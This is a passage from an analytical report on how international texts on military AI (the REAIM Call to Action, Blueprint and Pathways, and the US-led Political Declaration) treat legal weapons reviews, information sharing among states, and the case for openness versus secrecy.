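A nuclear clause cannot explain China's absence in 2026, because the Pathways do not contain one. That doesn't make legal reviews the likely obstacle, since China is a party to Additional Protocol I and already has a duty under Article 36 to review new weapons. A state also has to accept or refuse a summit text as a whole, so its refusal is weak evidence of its view on any single paragraph.

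The same caution applies to the United States, whose refusal came amid a wider change in its policy on military AI. It had endorsed the Blueprint, and when the Pathways appeared, its own rules required legal reviews of autonomous weapons. Paragraph 16 would have added little to what the Pentagon was already supposed to do.

The reasons Dawn reported for the low turnout concern the summit as a whole. Delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear being more restricted than their adversaries. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. She was speaking about the whole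 document, but her explanation could apply to paragraph 16, which is more concrete than the Blueprint's clause on reviews.

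## What did states promise to share, and what have they shared?

All four texts encourage states to exchange what they have learned about military AI, but only the Pathways to Action mention methods for legal reviews. None calls for states to publish the results of a review. By December 2026, the visible exchange of review practice consisted of little more than one conference session and some documents that governments had published for their own purposes.

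### What each clause covers

A state can be open about its legal reviews in several ways. It can share its method in detail, for example by explaining which lawyer signs a review and what test results they must see, and still keep the outcome of every review secret. It can publish an outcome, such as a finding that its target-ranking software is lawful for use against vehicles but not against people. Or it can agree a common standard with other states, so that all their reviewers ask the same questions or demand the same evidence.

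| Text | Sharing a method | Publishing a result | Agreeing a common standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, paragraphs 8, 14 and 18 | Possible, but reviews not named | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Political Declaration, closing promises | Possible, as "appropriate information" | Possible, but not required | States may refine or add measures |
| Blueprint, paragraph 11 | Possible, as good practice | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
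| Pathways, paragraph 23(a) | Named, within limits | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

In paragraph 14 of REAIM's Call to Action, the supporters promote the exchange of good practices and lessons learnt, so that states better understand one another's "national frameworks and policies". In paragraph 18, they encourage states to share knowledge and build their capacity. Their call in paragraph 8 for more exchange about "risk mitigation practices and procedures" is a little closer to the subject, because a legal review is arguably one of these. But a state could follow all three paragraphs without mentioning its legal reviews.

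The Political Declaration contains the firmest promise. Its endorsing states "will" release "appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures". The same clause commits them to making their endorsement public, which suggests that the information should be public too. A state that conducts legal reviews under paragraph B would have something to report. But each state decides what is appropriate, and the Declaration sets no deadline or format and names no body to receive the information. A state might meet the commitment with a short statement that it trains its soldiers in the law of war.

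The endorsing states also promise to continue their discussions and to refine the measures or add new ones they find appropriate. This promise is the clearest route to a common standard in any of the four texts, but it depends on the states continuing to meet.

Paragraph 11 of the Blueprint, in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), encourages legal review procedures and, as a separate item in the same sentence, the "exchange of information and consultations on good practices and lessons learned". It also invites companies, universities and others to help, partly by circulating case studies. A case study of an old review could show other lawyers how the reviewer reasoned without exposing a system now in use.

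Paragraph 23(a) of REAIM's Pathways is the only clause that connects legal reviews with information sharing. It recommends sharing appropriate information on "methodologies for legal reviews", along with national policies, oversight arrangements and ways of assessing risk. The sharing is voluntary and has to be consistent with national security. Lawand and colleagues think Article 84 of Additional Protocol I already obliges its parties to exchange their review procedures, so for those states the paragraph may require less than existing law does.

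The Pathways suggest practical ways to share. Paragraph 23 lists joint seminars, table-top exercises and visits, and mentions military academies as possible contributors. Paragraph 21 encourages each state to appoint a national contact for responsible AI, so foreign officials would at least know whom to ask.

The UN General Assembly has made a similar request to a wider group of states. In December 2024, it adopted a Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea voting against. The resolution calls on states to share good practices and lessons learned, according to Palayer and Bruun (2025) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook.

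### Paragraph F is about openness inside a defence ministry

Under Paragraph F of the Declaration, states should make the data, design methods and records behind their military AI "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks explain that this does not require a state to let anyone outside its own defence establishment understand or audit the material.

Paragraph F can still help a legal review. A military lawyer could reasonably count as "relevant" personnel and use the paragraph to ask engineers how the ranking software identifies a fighter. A ministry could also cite it when a supplier wants to keep its training data secret. But the paragraph does not entitle allied governments or the public to see anything.

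### The Maryland plenary of March 2024

The United States began the promised discussions with a meeting at the University of Maryland on 19 and 20 March 2024. According to the university's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI*, 161 representatives of 60 countries took part in person or online. Of the 54 endorsing states, one of which joined during the meeting, 46 attended, including the United States. The other 14 countries came as observers, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*.

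The Pentagon's approach dominated the agenda. Its officials presented their Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide the department had published four months earlier. States including South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were turning the Declaration's principles into national policy. The public accounts do not show whether any of these briefings covered legal reviews.

The participants then formed three working groups to work until the next plenary. Together, the groups covered nine of the Declaration's ten measures, all except paragraph A, the general request that armed forces adopt the principles.

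| Group | Led by | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Defined uses, testing, safeguards against failure |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Training, auditable documentation, appropriate care |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, unintended bias |

Breaking Defense wrote that the oversight group would look at "requiring legal reviews", and Palayer and Bruun use the word "mandating". Both terms describe a subject for discussion and do not show that the endorsing states had agreed to require reviews. Such a requirement would have gone further than paragraph B.

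A useful model procedure for legal reviews would have needed work from all three groups. Austria's group covered the legal review itself, the assurance group covered the test results a reviewer needs, and the accountability group covered the technical documentation. Palayer and Bruun report that the groups were to exchange technical knowledge, share best practices and develop technical standards, so their tasks allowed for this work.

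US officials hoped that the plenary would be held every year, with other endorsing states as hosts. According to an earlier Breaking Defense article, smaller groups would hold workshops and wargames between plenaries and report back to the full meeting, which would record the lessons and set the next year's agenda. The second plenary was due in 2025, at a place still to be chosen.

Work continued for at least part of 2024. In October, supporters of the Declaration held a side event at the United Nations, and UN Web TV's description mentions expert exchanges, shared best practices and help for states with less capacity. By the end of the year, 58 states had endorsed the Declaration. But Palayer and Bruun record no other plenary in 2024, and Austria's group appears to have published nothing. Its discussions were closed, so it may have produced papers for the participating governments.

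### How the US-led process ended

The planned 2025 plenary does not seem to have taken place. The process stopped when the US administration changed, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. That change came in January, about two months before the working groups would have completed their first year. Austria's group may therefore have lost its American support shortly before it was due to report.

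The Declaration outlasted the meetings. The other endorsing states can still publish information about their reviews, and the text does not prevent Austria or Canada from inviting them to another plenary. But they would have to replace the organiser of the first meeting and the source of much of its technical material. Just Security suggests that the REAIM summits could take over the practical work.

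In October 2025, the United States also voted against a new United Nations resolution on military AI, although it had supported the previous one. It warned that the resolution could lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology and over American forces, which it said would violate national sovereignty and hold back innovation.

The full General Assembly adopted the resolution in December by 167 votes to 5, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) in SIPRI's following yearbook. The United States, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The resolution's main practical decision was to hold three days of informal exchanges, so the United States was opposing a meeting where states would only have shared their views. It said it objected to where UN talks might lead, and its objection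 did not address the exchange of review methods between allies.

In January 2026, the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that permits "any lawful use" of AI and sets no other constraints. Just Security calls this phrase relatively unspecific. It concludes from the strategy and other statements that the administration has no interest in building international norms or helping other states apply responsible AI principles.

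The phrase's implications for legal reviews inside the United States are less obvious. If lawfulness is the only limit on a system, someone still has to decide what is lawful, and a legal review is one way to do that. The standard could make the reviewer's opinion more important, or it could encourage officials to assume that a use is lawful unless a lawyer objects. Either way, the standard gives the Pentagon no reason to show its reviews to other governments.

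### What states have shared about their reviews

The clearest example of shared practice comes from the Seoul summit in September 2024. One session covered how legal reviews could inform the development, purchase and use of military AI, and its title referred to "elements of good practice" and the current practices of Australia and France. HCSS (2024), the Hague research centre that runs the Global Commission's secretariat, names Rain Liivoja as a panellist but does not summarise the discussion. Australia and France had experience to share, as both were among the nine states with a known review mechanism in 2006, but the session is not evidence that the REAIM process led any state to start conducting reviews.

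Some governments have also published their rules. Directive 3000.09 is public, so a foreign ministry can see when the Pentagon requires a legal review and what law the review must address. Publication gives other states a useful part of the method, but not how much evidence satisfies the Pentagon's lawyers. The United States wrote the directive to govern the Pentagon, not to fulfil a promise to share.

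States had another opportunity to describe their legal reviews when the UN secretary-general asked for their views on military AI, though he asked about opportunities and challenges for peace and security, which gave them no particular reason to do so. His June 2025 report (A/80/78) drew on 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states. Bruun and colleagues compare this with the 73 states that contributed to his 2024 report on autonomous weapons, and suggest that governments have less developed positions on other uses of AI. Some states may have described their review procedures, but Bruun and colleagues do not mention legal reviews in their summary of the 2025 report. They list transparency and the sharing of good practices among the priorities that states proposed for future talks.

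The REAIM organisers gathered national views in a similar way before the summit in A Coruña. Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands held five regional consultations with help from France, Kenya and Pakistan. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ran the discussions and wrote a report on them. Governments without a review procedure could take part, but the meetings covered military AI policy in general.

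The exchanges that the United States had voted against took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 to discuss the secretary-general's conclusions. They were open to all UN members, the ICRC, companies and researchers, a much wider group than at the Maryland plenary. Delegations could describe how their lawyers review AI systems, but the resolution did not call for this. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the exchanges could become a permanent forum that brings the scattered talks together, but they expect difficulty because the great powers are reluctant to develop norms jointly.

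### The case for openness and the case for secrecy

The Pathways justify sharing mainly as a confidence-building measure that can reduce misunderstanding, miscalculation and unintended escalation (paragraph 23). For example, if a state reviewed an autonomous air-defence system and told its neighbours that the system could fire only at incoming missiles, they would have less reason to fear an accidental attack on their aircraft. But they would have to believe the statement, and a general description of the state's review method would reassure them much less than a finding about that system. This argument for sharing is therefore strongest for findings about specific systems, which are the information states are least willing to release.

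Sharing methods has a more certain benefit for states that have no review procedure. A small defence ministry could adapt another state's checklist, list of required tests or standard contract terms that give its lawyers access to a supplier's data. This would be a small burden on the sharing state. The recipient would still need lawyers and engineers to use the material, so the capacity-building in paragraph 24 of the Pathways matters as much as the documents.

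A state that buys AI systems would gain even more from seeing the seller's reviews. It must still reach its own conclusion, but the seller's test results and conditions of use would help its lawyers decide what to examine first. The two governments can share this information confidentially as part of the sale.

The main argument for secrecy is that a review's performance data could help an enemy. A review of the ranking software might record that it often mistakes ambulances for military trucks in heavy rain. An enemy who read this could move its trucks in heavy rain, or paint them to look like ambulances. The review might also reveal the system's sensors and their range. In Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, an analyst named Jin argues that military AI is so sensitive that states would struggle to verify compliance with any international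 rules. The prisoner's dilemma that Brekelmans described also applies to sharing, since a state that publishes its reviews cannot make a rival do the same.

States may also fear legal exposure. If a published review approved a system only for open country and a commander then used it in a city, victims' lawyers could cite the review as evidence that the state knew the risk. Publication would also reveal how a government interprets disputed rules and make it harder for that government to change its position later. These concerns are understandable, but the public has less interest in sparing a government embarrassment than in keeping weapon data from an enemy.

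Both arguments justify keeping many results secret. They are much weaker reasons to withhold methods, because a list of reviewers' questions reveals almost nothing about a particular system. A state could also release limited facts about its results, such as how many AI systems it reviewed in a year and how many it rejected or approved with conditions. Outsiders could then see whether its reviews ever change anything.

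Closed meetings are a possible compromise. Mallory Stewart, the US assistant secretary of state who opened the Maryland plenary, told Breaking Defense that the process gave governments a place to discuss the challenges they were facing. Officials are probably more willing to admit a failed review in private. The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot tell whether a group such as Austria's produced good advice, poor advice or none.

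### Should every state use the same standard?

States would find it hard to agree on a common legal standard because their treaty duties differ, so the same test could give the wrong answer for some of them. They also differ in resources. The Blueprint notes that they are at "varying stages" of adopting military AI, and a small ministry might be unable to run a test programme that the Pentagon can afford. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official at the Maryland plenary, stressed that the United States did not want to impose its standards on countries with different institutions and levels of technology.

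States also disagree about what the shared rules require. Palayer and Bruun describe a dispute in the 2024 UN talks over whether autonomous weapons would breach IHL if nobody could explain their behaviour or trace it back to a responsible person. Austria, Pakistan, Mexico and the ICRC were among those who thought they would, while the United States disagreed. Two reviewers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same test results if one followed Austria's view and the other followed the American one. Austria and the United States each led a working group under the Declaration, so states would probably have run into this disagreement there if they had tried to write a common legal test.

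The UN talks have not settled such questions. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they produced a weakened agreement in November 2026 after opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers. The agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

States could agree on a common review procedure more easily than on a common legal test. The procedure could require a lawyer to see error rates for each intended use, know where the engineers tested the system, and review it again after a major change. Each state would still apply its own law to the evidence. Every reviewer needs this information, even though states have different treaty duties. The cost of testing could be an obstacle, and a minimum standard that poor states could afford might be too low for advanced weapons. States could address this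 by asking for more evidence when a failure would be more dangerous, as Steene and Jenks suggest for the Declaration's tests.
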